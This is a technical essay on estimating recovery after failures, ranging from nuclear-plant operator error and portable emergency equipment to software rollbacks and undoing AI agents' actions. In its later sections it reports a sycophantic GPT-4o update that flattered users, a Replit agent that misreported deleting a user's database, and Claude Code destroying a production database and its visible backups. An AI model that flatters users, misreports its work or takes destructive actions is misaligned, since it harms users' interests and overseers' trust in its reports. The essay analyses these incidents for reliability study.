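Suppose that a crew has to line up a backup pump. It has a 1% chance of misreading the situation and a 1% chance of making an uncorrected mistake at the valves, so $P_c = 1 - 0.99^2$, or about 0.02. The job takes 40 minutes on average, and the core can do without cooling for 60. Both times are uncertain, with independent normal distributions and a standard deviation of 10 minutes each. The difference between them then has a mean of 20 minutes and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10^2+10^2} = 14.1$, and

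$$P_t = \Phi\left(\frac{40-60}{14.1}\right) = 0.079.$$

The error probability is $1 - 0.98 \times 0.921$, or 0.097. An analyst who compared only the averages would see 20 minutes to spare and miss four-fifths of it. With other time windows, the results are:

| Average time available | $P_t$ | Human error probability |
|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 60 minutes | 0.079 | 0.097 |
| 80 minutes | 0.002 | 0.022 |
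| 120 minutes | below 0.0001 | 0.020 |

More time helps a great deal up to about 80 minutes and hardly at all after that. The formula can also be written as $P_c + (1-P_c)P_t$, which has the same form as a nonrecovery curve in which a share $P_c$ is never recovered. The formula assumes that a crew that has misunderstood the situation never corrects itself.

The NRC has a similar concern about very small error probabilities. Even with enough time, operators may make a mistake that keeps them from ever taking the right action. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators had many hours and still made mistakes. The NRC therefore recommends a minimum error probability of $10^{-5}$ for any single action. Analysts can use a value as low as $10^{-6}$ only for a familiar, well-practised response with a light workload, very ample time, many cues and procedures that lead the crew to check whether the action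 worked.

### More than one recovery in the same accident

Multiplying the failure probabilities of several recoveries can quickly make the risk of a serious accident look negligible. To prevent this, the NRC lets analysts credit the recovery of only one failed train (one of the redundant sets of equipment) per system. If two emergency generators have failed, staff will probably concentrate on the one that looks easier to fix, so only that one gets credit. If they can't fix it, the NRC expects them to turn to portable equipment rather than the other generator.

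Recovering two different systems is plausible if staff have plenty of time or if one of the jobs is simple, such as resetting a tripped system from the control room. It is also more plausible if the plant needs the systems at different times. For example, a crew might restore feedwater to remove heat early in an accident and later restore the system for long-term cooling. Restoring both feedwater and high-pressure injection would be much harder, because the plant needs both early.

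A second recovery attempt has less time available because the first has used some of it. Suppose the crew in the example has two ways of restoring cooling, each with an error probability of 0.097 if tried first. Multiplying these gives a probability of 0.009 that both fail. But if the crew spends 20 minutes on the first, it has only 40 minutes on average for the second, for which the error probability in the table is 0.51. The probability that both fail is then 0.05, more than five times as high.

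Alternatives can also share a part. If several portable pumps need the same suction hose and it splits, none of them will work without a spare hose. If each of two pumps fails to start with probability 0.03 and the hose fails with probability 0.01, the probability that both pumps fail to start is 0.0009, but including the hose raises the overall failure probability to about 0.011.

The link between failures is hardest to estimate when it comes from a mistaken belief. At Three Mile Island, coolant escaped through an open relief valve for a long time despite new signs of the problem and the arrival of new people. A crew that has misread the accident may choose the wrong recovery, see it fail and then choose another for the same wrong reason. Having ten more minutes may make no difference. The NRC tells analysts to look for things that could change the crew's thinking, such as a shift change,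 a different team or a clear new alarm.

Analysts usually set a minimum of $10^{-5}$ for the combined probability of several human errors in one sequence. If three actions each had an error probability of 0.01, the product would be $10^{-6}$, so the analyst would use $10^{-5}$ instead unless there were good evidence that the errors were independent.

### Treating a success as something that could have failed

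In an event assessment, the analyst treats whatever failed as failed, but assumes that whatever worked could have failed with its normal probability. The NRC calls this the "Failure Memory Approach". It applies to people as well as equipment, so if an operator restarted a pump during the event, the model still includes a chance that the operator would have failed to restart it.

Analysts allow for the chance that a successful recovery could have failed, though this may seem unfair to a crew that did its job. If they counted every success as certain, any event that ended safely would have had no risk, and the assessment would be useless. A single success is also weak evidence that a recovery is reliable, because even one that fails half the time will often succeed.

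The rule also covers damage that somebody prevented. For example, a worker sent to check a running pump finds an oil leak and stops the pump before its bearings are destroyed. The leak is easy to repair, but the worker might have arrived too late to save the bearings. If the chance of that was 10%, and staff would fail to repair the leak in time in 10% of the remaining cases, the probability of nonrecovery is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$. An analyst who considered only the final state would count only the failure to repair the leak and get 0.1.

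### Portable emergency equipment

FLEX, the nuclear industry's programme of portable emergency equipment, has been the main test of these rules. After the Fukushima accident, the NRC ordered US plants in March 2012 to prepare for a long loss of both all alternating-current power and their normal source of cooling water. Plants bought portable generators, pumps and compressors, which staff would move into place, connect and run. Unlike most repairs, these actions have procedures, training and equipment on site.

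Plant owners wanted their risk models to include the equipment. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the industry, argues that including it makes the models more accurate and lets owners take credit for the additional safety margin. For example, a lower estimated risk can justify keeping another safety system out of service longer.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, proposed two shortcuts for crediting recovery: a qualitative argument and a simplified calculation that started from a human error probability of 0.1. NRC staff (2015) objected that no analysis or data supported the 0.1. They also said that qualitative arguments could not replace numerical inputs and should leave out equipment stored off site. The agency has not endorsed either proposal.

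#### What the reliability data showed

The industry then collected data, and the Pressurized Water Reactor Owners Group (PWROG), an association of plant operators, drafted a set of failure rates that government reviewers examined in March 2020. According to Idaho National Laboratory, for equipment with few tests the draft took the failure rates of permanently installed equipment and adjusted them by factors that the analysts chose. The NRC's *Regulatory Audit Summary* (2020) criticised the reliance on judgement and the lack of a clear definition of failure. Some generator starts had counted as successes because staff could use charging cables, but the reviewers could not tell whether any procedure required the cables to be kept nearby. An analyst who later adds the cables to the model as a recovery also risks counting them twice.

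The final version, by Degonish (2022), in *FLEX Equipment Data Collection and Analysis*, dropped the disputed method and defined what counted as a failure. It covers 99 plants:

| | Failures to start | Start attempts | Probability | Failures while running | Hours run | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable diesel generators | 67 | 1,549 | 0.044 | 9 | 937 | 0.010 |
| Portable diesel pumps | 75 | 2,236 | 0.034 | 16 | 1,065 | 0.016 |
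| Portable motor-driven pumps | 3 | 475 | 0.007 | 3 | 224 | 0.016 |

On these figures, a portable generator has a 25% chance of failing to start or of stopping within 24 hours. Most of that comes from the running failure rate, which is less certain than the chance of failing to start. The generators ran for an average of 36 minutes per start, so applying the rate to a full day is a large extrapolation. Some of the running hours are estimates, because not every plant supplied them. The 90% interval for the rate is 0.0003 to 0.033 per hour, which gives a 1% to 54% chance of stopping within a day.

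The data could be biased either way. Most of the generator tests ran without an electrical load, and the NRC reviewers noted that these tests can miss faults in the cooling or engine controls. But Degonish notes that the data may include early defects that plants have since fixed. Degonish also gave no recovery credit for dead batteries that staff could have dealt with in under 15 minutes by following a procedure. The data contain no estimate of common-cause failure, which would matter for a plant that relies on a spare generator of the same type.

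#### The dispute over failure rates

The operator of Nine Mile Point Unit 1 in New York preferred not to use these numbers. It argued that the owners' group data were too pessimistic and assumed that portable equipment fails at twice the rate of installed equipment. In *Staff Observations on Response to Questions 06 & 22*, Guzman (2023) relayed the NRC staff's reply that the factor of two looked arbitrary and that the industry's own data put failures to start at 10 to 16 times the installed rate. The staff added that doubts about the data could not justify the operator's number. The operator had called the effect of this uncertainty minor, but staff found that it changed the permitted time out of service by 50% or more for two of the plant's systems.

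The operator also argued that short tests exaggerate the running failure rate, since machines tend to fail soon after they start. According to Guzman, the staff answered that the data already count a generator that stops before reaching stable operation as a failure to start. That removes much of the problem, but a generator could still be more likely to fail in its first stable half-hour than in its twentieth hour.

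The NRC has also changed its numbers. In 2020 a derecho, a line of violent windstorms, cut offsite power to the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. According to PWROG (2021), the NRC's analysis of that event used three times the nominal failure rates for FLEX equipment. That multiplier is much closer to the Nine Mile Point factor than to the later data.

#### The case against withholding credit

In its response to the derecho analysis, PWROG asked for more realism throughout, including realistic failure rates, newer human reliability methods, and recognition of when grid power could have returned as well as when it did. It also concluded from the plant's clear instructions for changing clogged strainers on the diesel generators that a simple recovery is easier to credit when it is written into a procedure. Written instructions presumably also make the recovery more likely to work.

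The general argument for including FLEX is strong, because a model without it describes the plant as it used to be. NRC policy calls for realistic risk models, and when the NRC published a large risk study of one plant as it stood in 2012, it added a separate analysis with FLEX to better represent the current plant.

As a rough calculation, suppose that a blackout leads to core damage unless a portable generator runs for 24 hours, and that staff fail to deploy it with probability 0.1, the industry's original figure. With the failure rates from the owners' group data, the portable supply fails in about 33% of blackouts. With the operator's shortcut of doubling the rates for installed generators, it fails in about 15%. If the owners' group data are right, giving no credit makes the risk about three times too high, and the shortcut understates it by more than half.

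Analysts also have to include the credit in both cases that an event assessment compares, the plant with the defect and the plant without it. Suppose that a plant without FLEX would normally have 10 core-damage accidents per million years from blackouts, and 30 while a generator is defective, so the defect adds 20. If FLEX prevents two-thirds of the accidents in both cases, the defect adds only about 7, and a model without FLEX exaggerates the importance of the defect. But an analyst who credited FLEX only in the case with the defect would compare 10 with 10 and conclude that the defect did no harm. The NRC requires credit in both cases unless the equipment could help only in the case with the defect.

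As of December 2025, the NRC's plant models included FLEX equipment with its credit switched off, so analysts had to activate it for each assessment. The NRC planned to switch it on by default, perhaps with a data update due in 2026. Even then, FLEX would receive no credit if the reactor was also losing coolant through a leak or its early cooling had failed, because staff would probably not have time to set up the equipment.

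Analysts who credit FLEX may also have to remove credit for repairing the emergency generators. At most plants with minimum staffing, the people trying to repair the generators would have to stop and deploy the portable equipment. To save the batteries, staff may also have disconnected circuits that the generators need. On Wierman's repair curve, a failed generator has a 69% chance of being repaired within 24 hours, but only a 20% chance if the crew leaves after two hours. The NRC's models still credit generator repair at 24 and 72 hours, but the NRC tells analysts to remove that credit unless the plant has enough people to do both jobs and has procedures and training for reconnecting the circuits.

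## Withdrawing a faulty software or model version

The usual way to recover from a faulty software release is to put the previous version back into service. This is recovery, not repair, because the defect remains in the new version for engineers to fix later. It looks like an easy case for recovery credit, since the previous version worked last week and a developer can often switch back to it with one command. But the switch is only one part of the time during which the fault does harm:

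$$T = T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{execute}} + T_{\text{restore}}$$

Detection runs from when the fault goes live until someone knows something is wrong. Decision covers finding the change responsible and choosing to withdraw it. Execution, the only stage a rollback drill measures, lasts until the old version is running everywhere. Restoration lasts until the affected users or machines are working again.

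### A rollback that spread the fault

On 1 August 2012, the stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software release, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight's order router, which ran on eight servers, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. It still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was complete, and nobody retested the function. For a new trading programme, engineers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once activated the old function. A technician missed one server when installing the new code. When flagged orders reached that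 server, Power Peg started up and, without its counter, kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades.

Starting at 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but they weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff quickly saw large positions building up and knew something was wrong, but the router kept trading while they searched for the cause.

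In one attempt to stop the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Flagged orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. If orders were spread evenly, going from one faulty server to eight would have made errors eight times as frequent. The old code had been harmless before the release only because no orders carried the flag, and flagged orders kept arriving after Knight restored it.

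A risk model that includes rollback may therefore need a transition to a worse state as well as one to a safe state. Suppose that a fault costs $10 million a minute, roughly Knight's average, and that a rollback takes 5 minutes and works 80% of the time. If it fails, the team needs another 10 minutes to disconnect the system. The expected loss is $70 million if a failed rollback leaves the loss rate unchanged, but $210 million if it multiplies that rate by eight.

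Knight could have stopped the orders by disconnecting the router, without diagnosing the fault. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to do this. Even then, Knight would have had to sell or buy back the shares it had already traded. When the errors stopped, it held unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in stocks it had bought and about $3.15 billion in stocks it had sold short.

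### Withdrawing a file and restoring the machines

The security company CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty update much faster, but its customers took days to recover. According to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the company released a configuration file for its Windows software at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024. The file supplied 21 input fields where the software expected 20, and the mismatch crashed Windows. CrowdStrike replaced the file at 05:27, so detection, decision and execution together took 78 minutes.

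Machines that came online after 05:27 were safe. Many of those that had already crashed restarted and crashed again before they could download the corrected file. Rebooting fixed some of them, preferably on a wired network because it connects faster. On others, someone had to delete the faulty file by hand, which could require a recovery key if the disk was encrypted. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair on 22 July. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices had crashed, according to CBS News' *CrowdStrike says more than 97% of Windows sensors are back online*.

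CrowdStrike published two restoration figures. More than 97% of its Windows sensors (the installed copies of its software) were online 5.8 days after the release, and about 99% after 10.8 days. Both percentages are relative to all sensors before the update, including those on machines that never crashed. If a share $c$ of the machines crashed, the nonrecovery probability is below $0.03/c$ at the earlier time and about $0.01/c$ at the later one:

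| Share of machines that crashed | Still down at 5.8 days | Still down at 10.8 days |
|---|---|---|
| All | below 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Half | below 0.06 | 0.02 |
| A quarter | below 0.12 | 0.04 |
| A tenth | below 0.30 | 0.10 |

The number of connected sensors normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the last column is consistent with full recovery or with twice the values shown. The curve is very rough, but it shows that the 78 minutes measure the withdrawal and give almost no indication of how long a crashed machine stayed down.

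*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) provides independent measurements for the first two days. Repeated scans of US hospitals' internet-facing systems found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. Of the affected hospitals, 58.1% recovered within 6 hours and 7.8% took more than 48, though these percentages apparently refer only to the 553 hospitals flagged by scans of network addresses. A separate check of the record-system interfaces of 52 healthcare organisations gave a median downtime of 5.1 hours. The scans ran only every two and a half to three hours and couldn't reach computers inside the hospitals, which may have taken longer to fix.

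CrowdStrike has since begun releasing such files in stages. If the first stage had reached 1% of machines and the company had withdrawn the file just as quickly, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, though each would have been just as hard to restore.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

A staged release helps only if the early users reveal the fault. Before OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025, it tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The update turned out to be sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives enough dates to reconstruct the withdrawal:

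| Stage | Dates in April 2025 | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Thursday 24, when the rollout began, to Sunday 27 | 3 days |
| Decision | Sunday 27 to Monday 28 | under 1 day |
| Execution | Monday 28 to Tuesday 29 | 24 hours |
| Restoration | none given | unknown |

OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, confirms the rollback but gives no clock times. It reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week.

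Detection took most of the five days. Halving the execution time would have saved 12 hours, half as much as noticing the problem a day earlier. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, but some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because the measured results were good.

Recovery also came in steps. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which it says reduced much of the harm before the full rollback began. A risk model with only "failed" and "working" states could not represent this partial recovery.

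The rollback changed only later replies, so it could not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice. OpenAI gives no estimate of how many people did. Lonkar (2026) notes more generally in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* that restoring a configuration does not undo irreversible actions outside the system. An agent's changes to files and data therefore need a separate means of recovery.

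### Three overlapping faults in Claude Code

In April 2026, Anthropic published start and end dates for three faults in its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* also describes what delayed each correction:

| Change | Introduced | Corrected | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
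| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic had deliberately lowered the default amount of reasoning to cut long waits. Users soon complained that the agent seemed less intelligent. The company first tried to make the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default, and it eventually reversed the change. It seems to have spent most of those 34 days deciding whether to do so.

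The deletion fault was much harder to find. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent kept losing the record of why it had taken earlier actions. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

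Several weeks of internal testing had found no problems with the instruction to write less. During the wider investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic immediately reverted the change.

The three faults overlapped, so they can't be treated as separate outages. Correcting the default on 7 April did not restore normal service for sessions with the deletion bug. At least one fault was active for 41 of the 47 days from 4 March to 20 April, although the average fault lasted 18 days. The overlap also slowed detection, because different users had different problems at different times and their reports looked like ordinary variation in feedback.

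Anthropic reset subscribers' usage limits as compensation, but code the agent had written in those weeks remained in users' projects. Fortune (2026) reported that cybersecurity professionals warned the code's quality might have become dangerously poor.

### When an incident starts and ends

Published durations depend heavily on which events the developer counts as the start and the end. OpenAI's *Codex Github Issues* (2026), a status log for its coding product, covers 34 minutes. OpenAI took 13 minutes from the first notice to identify the problem, 9 more to apply a mitigation and another 12 to recover fully. The log starts with the first notice, so it leaves out the time before anyone detected the problem. The GPT-4o incident lasted five days, or two if counted from when OpenAI recognised the problem.

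The end of an incident can be just as uncertain. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a fault that, from 5 August 2025, sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, after 30 days. The fix reached all of its own platforms and Google's cloud service by 16 September, after 42 days, but was still rolling out on Amazon's service when the postmortem appeared. Yet Anthropic's status log, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the incident resolved on 17 September. For Amazon's customers, the recovery time is censored at about 43 days.

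Duration is also a poor measure of how many people a fault affected. For the first 24 days, the routing fault hit about 0.8% of requests to one model. A routine change to how the company balanced traffic then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, so much of the harm may have come in the last few days before the fix.

Two other faults described in the same postmortem began on 25 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions, and Anthropic rolled back the change responsible on 2 September. This seems to be the fault that Willison lists at 56.5 hours in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, because the larger Opus 4.1 model recovered on 28 August while Sonnet 4 did not. The other fault came from a compiler bug that sometimes corrupted the choice of the next word. Anthropic withdrew the change involved from one model on 4 September and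 from another on 12 September, after noticing further complaints.

A fault can also return in a later model. In training, OpenAI accidentally rewarded one of ChatGPT's optional personalities for mentioning goblins. It retired the personality in March 2026, and the mentions became less common. This recovered the product but did not repair the training process. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and the mentions increased again, according to the company's *Where the goblins came from*.

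### The mean time to recovery

Software teams often report a mean time to recovery. The mean is of little use when harm occurs at a deadline. It is the right measure when harm builds up at a constant rate, because the expected harm is that rate multiplied by the mean recovery time. Even then, a few very long recoveries can make the observed mean unreliable.

The hospital measurements include both short and long outages. An exponential curve that matches the 58.1% recovery at 6 hours predicts that only 0.1% of hospitals would still be down at 48 hours, but 7.8% were. A lognormal curve that matches both figures has $\sigma = 1.71$, close to the value for switchyard outages at US nuclear plants. Its median is 4.2 hours and its mean is 18 hours.

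Suppose that a software team has 50 incidents a year with recovery times from this lognormal. The standard error of its yearly average, as a fraction of the true mean, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{e^{\sigma^2}-1}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{e^{1.71^2}-1}{50}} \approx 0.59.$$

The average recovery time could easily rise even in a year when every recovery became 20% faster. Getting its standard error down to 10% of the average would take about 1,800 incidents. Counting how many incidents last longer than eight hours works better, because the expected share is about 35%, with a standard error of about a fifth of that.

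The hospitals all had the same fault, so the spread in their recovery times reflects differences between sites, not between incidents. Recovery times may vary even more across different incidents. The AI developers' examples alone range from 34 minutes to more than six weeks.

### Which incidents become public

A nonrecovery curve built from the GPT-4o update and Anthropic's six faults would not be a reasonable estimate for the next faulty release, whether it used the first correction date for each or the latest known date. Using the first date, the median is 10 days and the mean is 15, and five of the seven lasted longer than a week. Using the latest known date raises the median to 15 days and the mean to at least 18.

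Developers seldom write a long postmortem about a fault they fixed in minutes. Suppose a developer finds 100 faults, of which 90 last an hour and 10 last two weeks, and publishes postmortems on one short fault and five long ones. Five-sixths of the published faults lasted two weeks, compared with a tenth of all the faults. An analyst who knew the chances of publication for short and long faults could correct for this by counting the published short fault 90 times and each long one twice, but outsiders don't know those chances.

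Faults that nobody notices bias the curve the other way. If the same developer has five more faults that stay in service indefinitely, the true share lasting at least two weeks is 15 in 105, or 14%. Weighting cannot correct for those five, because they never appear in postmortems. They also belong in the never-recovered share.

A developer could estimate how many faults its checks miss by testing them on known faults. Anthropic tested its automated code reviewer on the changes that had caused the deletion bug. Given enough of the surrounding code, the reviewer found the bug when using Claude Opus 4.7 but not Opus 4.6. One bug is far too few to estimate a detection probability, but the same test on a large set of past and deliberately planted faults could provide an estimate.

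## Undoing what an AI agent has done

Withdrawing a faulty model version doesn't bring back the files an agent has already deleted. For that, the data itself has to return to an earlier recorded state. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for doing this exactly:

- A version history, or a copy made before the action, holds the complete earlier state.
- Whoever needs to undo the action can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
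- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

They treat protecting later work as a separate test. If an agent corrupts a document on Monday and a colleague adds a page on Tuesday, restoring Sunday's copy can meet all three conditions and still lose the new page.

### Context, workspace and outside effects

An agent's context is the text its model works from, such as its instructions, its earlier reasoning and the results of its tool calls. Its workspace is the set of files it can change. Software can save and restore both, but restoring only one misleads the agent. Restoring only the files leaves the context describing work that no longer exists, while restoring only the context leaves changes in the files that the agent has no record of making.

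Some agents also keep memories from one task to the next, and these memories may need correcting too. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on such agents. They found that research focuses more on accumulating and retrieving information than on recovering from bad information, and they call rollback "the rarest capability".

Payments, orders and messages take effect outside the workspace, so restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo them. The best remedy is often compensation, a further action that makes up for the first. For example, a refund returns a customer's money, but not the overdraft fee the customer paid in the meantime. Disclosure is harder to reverse, because people who have read a message still know what it said after it is deleted.

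Rollback can even cause a new outside effect. If an agent pays an invoice and then returns to a checkpoint from before the payment, its restored context shows the invoice as unpaid, so it may pay again. Waghmare and Sufi describe ACRFence, a system that records irreversible effects and uses the record to restrict what an agent retries after a restore.

### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' tools into five classes, each with a suggested policy. They applied the scheme to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools:

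| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Changes nothing outside the agent | Act | 333 (62.1%) |
| R1, restorable | Meets the three conditions | Act, then notify | 31 (5.8%) |
| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | 18 (3.4%) |
| R3, hard to recover | Needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 39 (7.3%) |
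| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, permanent destruction or another effect that nobody can recall or make up for | Never act alone | 115 (21.5%) |

These labels are draft judgments made with AI assistance, not measurements of how often an undo works. The shares are percentages of tools, not of calls. An agent may edit hundreds of files for every message it sends, so 21.5% isn't the chance that its next action is irreversible.

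Sufi reviewed a sample of the labels and rated 148 tools. Only 75 of these ratings (50.7%) matched the draft, while 67 were higher and 6 were lower. The review was hardly independent, since Sufi is a coauthor and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the tools. The sample also included every R1 and R2 tool, so the match rate isn't an estimate of agreement across all 536 tools.

The draft and the review disagree most about which tools are restorable, the class that matters most for recovery credit. The sample contained all 31 tools the draft called restorable, but the review put only two tools in that class. Waghmare and Sufi attribute the differences partly to assumptions about who might observe a change and who can carry out recovery. An analyst would have to settle both questions for a particular deployment before giving credit for rollback.

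### Undo commands that destroy later work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested what undo commands actually do. In one experiment, an agent's edit changed a text file and another person then sometimes edited the same file. They tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit, on four versions of the file, and all four versions gave the same results:

| Later edit by someone else | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged since | Merge the versions |
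|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| In another paragraph | Later work lost | No undo, later work kept | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| On the same line | Later work lost | No undo, later work kept | No undo, later work kept |

They found similar problems in Git, which programmers use to record successive versions of their code as commits. The standard command for undoing the latest commit worked in ordinary cases. But if the agent had committed in the middle of a merge, the command lost the markers that record the merge. If a colleague had committed after the agent, it removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

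In SQLite, a small database system, deleting a table that the agent had created usually returned the database to its earlier state. If the table numbered its rows automatically, an empty internal table stayed behind. If someone had since added a row to the new table, deleting the table erased that row too, and the database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. This deletion would pass a test that only compares the restored state with the original.

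Overwritten values were harder to restore. The tool made each update permanent before returning, so the database's rollback command could not undo it. A saved copy of the old value made recovery possible if nobody had changed the same row since.

The tests used cases constructed to check particular claims, so they can't show how often an undo fails in practice, but they do show why delay matters. Suppose colleagues edit a shared file at random, once every 8 hours on average. One hour after the agent's mistake, the chance that restoring the whole file destroys nobody's work is $e^{-1/8}$, or 0.88. It falls to 0.37 after 8 hours and 0.05 after 24 hours. The chance of restoring grid power doesn't shrink in this way, because an outage that has lasted a day can usually still be ended.

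### Rewinding an agent in the middle of a task

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a system that lets an agent undo its own recent work. It restores the context and the workspace together:

1. The program saves the context and the workspace files each time it calls the model. Each pair is a checkpoint.
2. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it asks for a list of up to 80 earlier checkpoints, with a summary of what happened after each.
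3. The agent picks one and writes a note about what went wrong and what to try instead.
4. The program restores the files and the context, adds the note and lets the agent continue. It takes the results of earlier tool calls from a log and doesn't run the tools again, so a request sent before the checkpoint doesn't go out twice.

They tested the system on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. After each submission, a checking program told the agent only about the first requirement it had not met. A run ended in failure when five submissions in a row fell short on the same requirement. These are the success rates, averaged over three runs:

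| After a failed submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restart from the beginning, with notes | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

For the smaller model, the gap between rewinding and restarting could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

One task shows why an intermediate checkpoint can help. Agents had to repair a software library and catalogue some image files without changing them. Six of the files were deliberately malformed, and running the catalogue program with the wrong setting overwrote those six. An agent that continued from there could only make imitations, which didn't match the originals. An agent that restarted the task got the files back but lost its finished repairs, and it failed after 26 restarts. An agent using AgentRewind went back to just before the catalogue step, kept its repairs and completed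 the task.

Partial restoration can be worse than none. When Zhuang and colleagues restored GPT-5.4's context but not the files, the success rate was 43.9%, compared with 62.2% when the agent continued without restoring anything. Restoring the files but not the context gave 65.9%. Restoring both without the note gave 51.2%, probably because the agent tended to repeat its mistake.

The probability of recovery also depends on when rewind becomes available. Zhuang and colleagues gave the agent another chance in 50 runs that had already failed, starting from the same point. It recovered in 30% of them with rewind and in 8% without. In the main test, where GPT-5.4 could rewind from the start, failures fell from 37.8% of runs to 12.2%, a reduction of about two-thirds. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the 50 runs had already proved difficult and a new run can go better by luck.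 But an analyst who applied the two-thirds figure to an agent that is already stuck would probably overestimate how much rewind helps.

AgentRewind can't undo network requests, calls to outside services or changes to processes running outside the workspace. It also skips some files, including those that hold secrets. If the workspace is a Git repository, it restores the files but leaves the agent's commits in the history. In these tests, a checking program notified the agent that its work was wrong, but an agent that deletes the wrong database may get no such message.

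### Keeping the lessons of a failed attempt

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) leaves less of the decision to the agent. The agent can only request a rollback, and a separate call to the same model reviews the request. Reviews also happen on a schedule, to catch problems the agent has missed. If the reviewer approves a rollback, the system looks for the latest checkpoint before the obstacle appeared, to keep as much good work as possible.

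The system also keeps the agent's memory of general facts about the environment and the reasons for the failure, but it drops claims about the agent's current situation. For example, if the agent found a key and learned which door it opens, the fact about the door remains true after a rollback, but the agent no longer has the key.

Yu and colleagues tested the parts separately on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, using the model DeepSeek-V3:

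| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Standard agent without recovery | 67.9% |
| Rollback without retained lessons | 69.4% |
| Retained lessons without rollback | 70.5% |
| Both | 76.8% |
| GA-Rollback, an earlier rollback system | 53.5% |

Rollback alone added only 1.5 percentage points, and the earlier system did much worse than an agent with no recovery. The earlier system rolled back about three times per task, compared with 0.9 for the new method, so its agents may have discarded good work or run out of steps.

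AgentRewind lost 37 points without its notes, compared with 7 here, but the tasks and models were different. Both studies suggest that an agent needs some record of the failed attempt to benefit much from rollback. Neither measures recovery from outside effects, and ScienceWorld is entirely a simulation that the system can reset.

### Deleted production databases

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit told a user that it had deleted his database. He later told Fortune (2025) that the agent was wrong and that he should have challenged it. An agent's account of the damage is therefore poor evidence of whether recovery is possible. Two incidents in 2026 have better timelines.

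In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code deleted the database behind DataTalks.Club, an online course platform run by the engineer Alexey Grigorev. Grigorev described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published under the name alexeyondata, and Fortune (2026) also covered it. He was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a file listing what exists. That file was on his old laptop, so Terraform began to duplicate everything. He stopped it and asked the agent to remove the duplicates.

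Grigorev then copied the old file to the new laptop, and the agent replaced the current file with it without his noticing. The list now included the real system, so when the agent told Terraform to destroy everything on it, the command removed the database, which held two and a half years of coursework, and all the automatic backups that Grigorev could see.

| Approximate time | Event |
|---|---|
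| Thursday, 11 p.m. | The agent's command deletes the system |
| Midnight | Grigorev pays for faster support from Amazon Web Services (AWS), his cloud provider |
| Friday, 12:30 a.m. | AWS finds a backup that is not visible to him |
| 1 to 2 a.m. | AWS support passes the case to an internal team |
| 10 p.m. | The database is back in service |

A backup had survived, but only AWS could restore it. More than 21 of the 23 hours came after AWS had found the backup, so the recovery time depended mostly on AWS's internal process. Customers can't estimate from their own records how long that process will take, just as plant staff can't estimate from plant drills how quickly a grid operator will restore power. AWS presumably has records of how long many such recoveries took.

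The recovery may not have been exact. The last nightly backup that Grigorev knew of was from 2 a.m. on Thursday. If AWS restored that backup, 21 hours of coursework could be missing, but he reports no loss.

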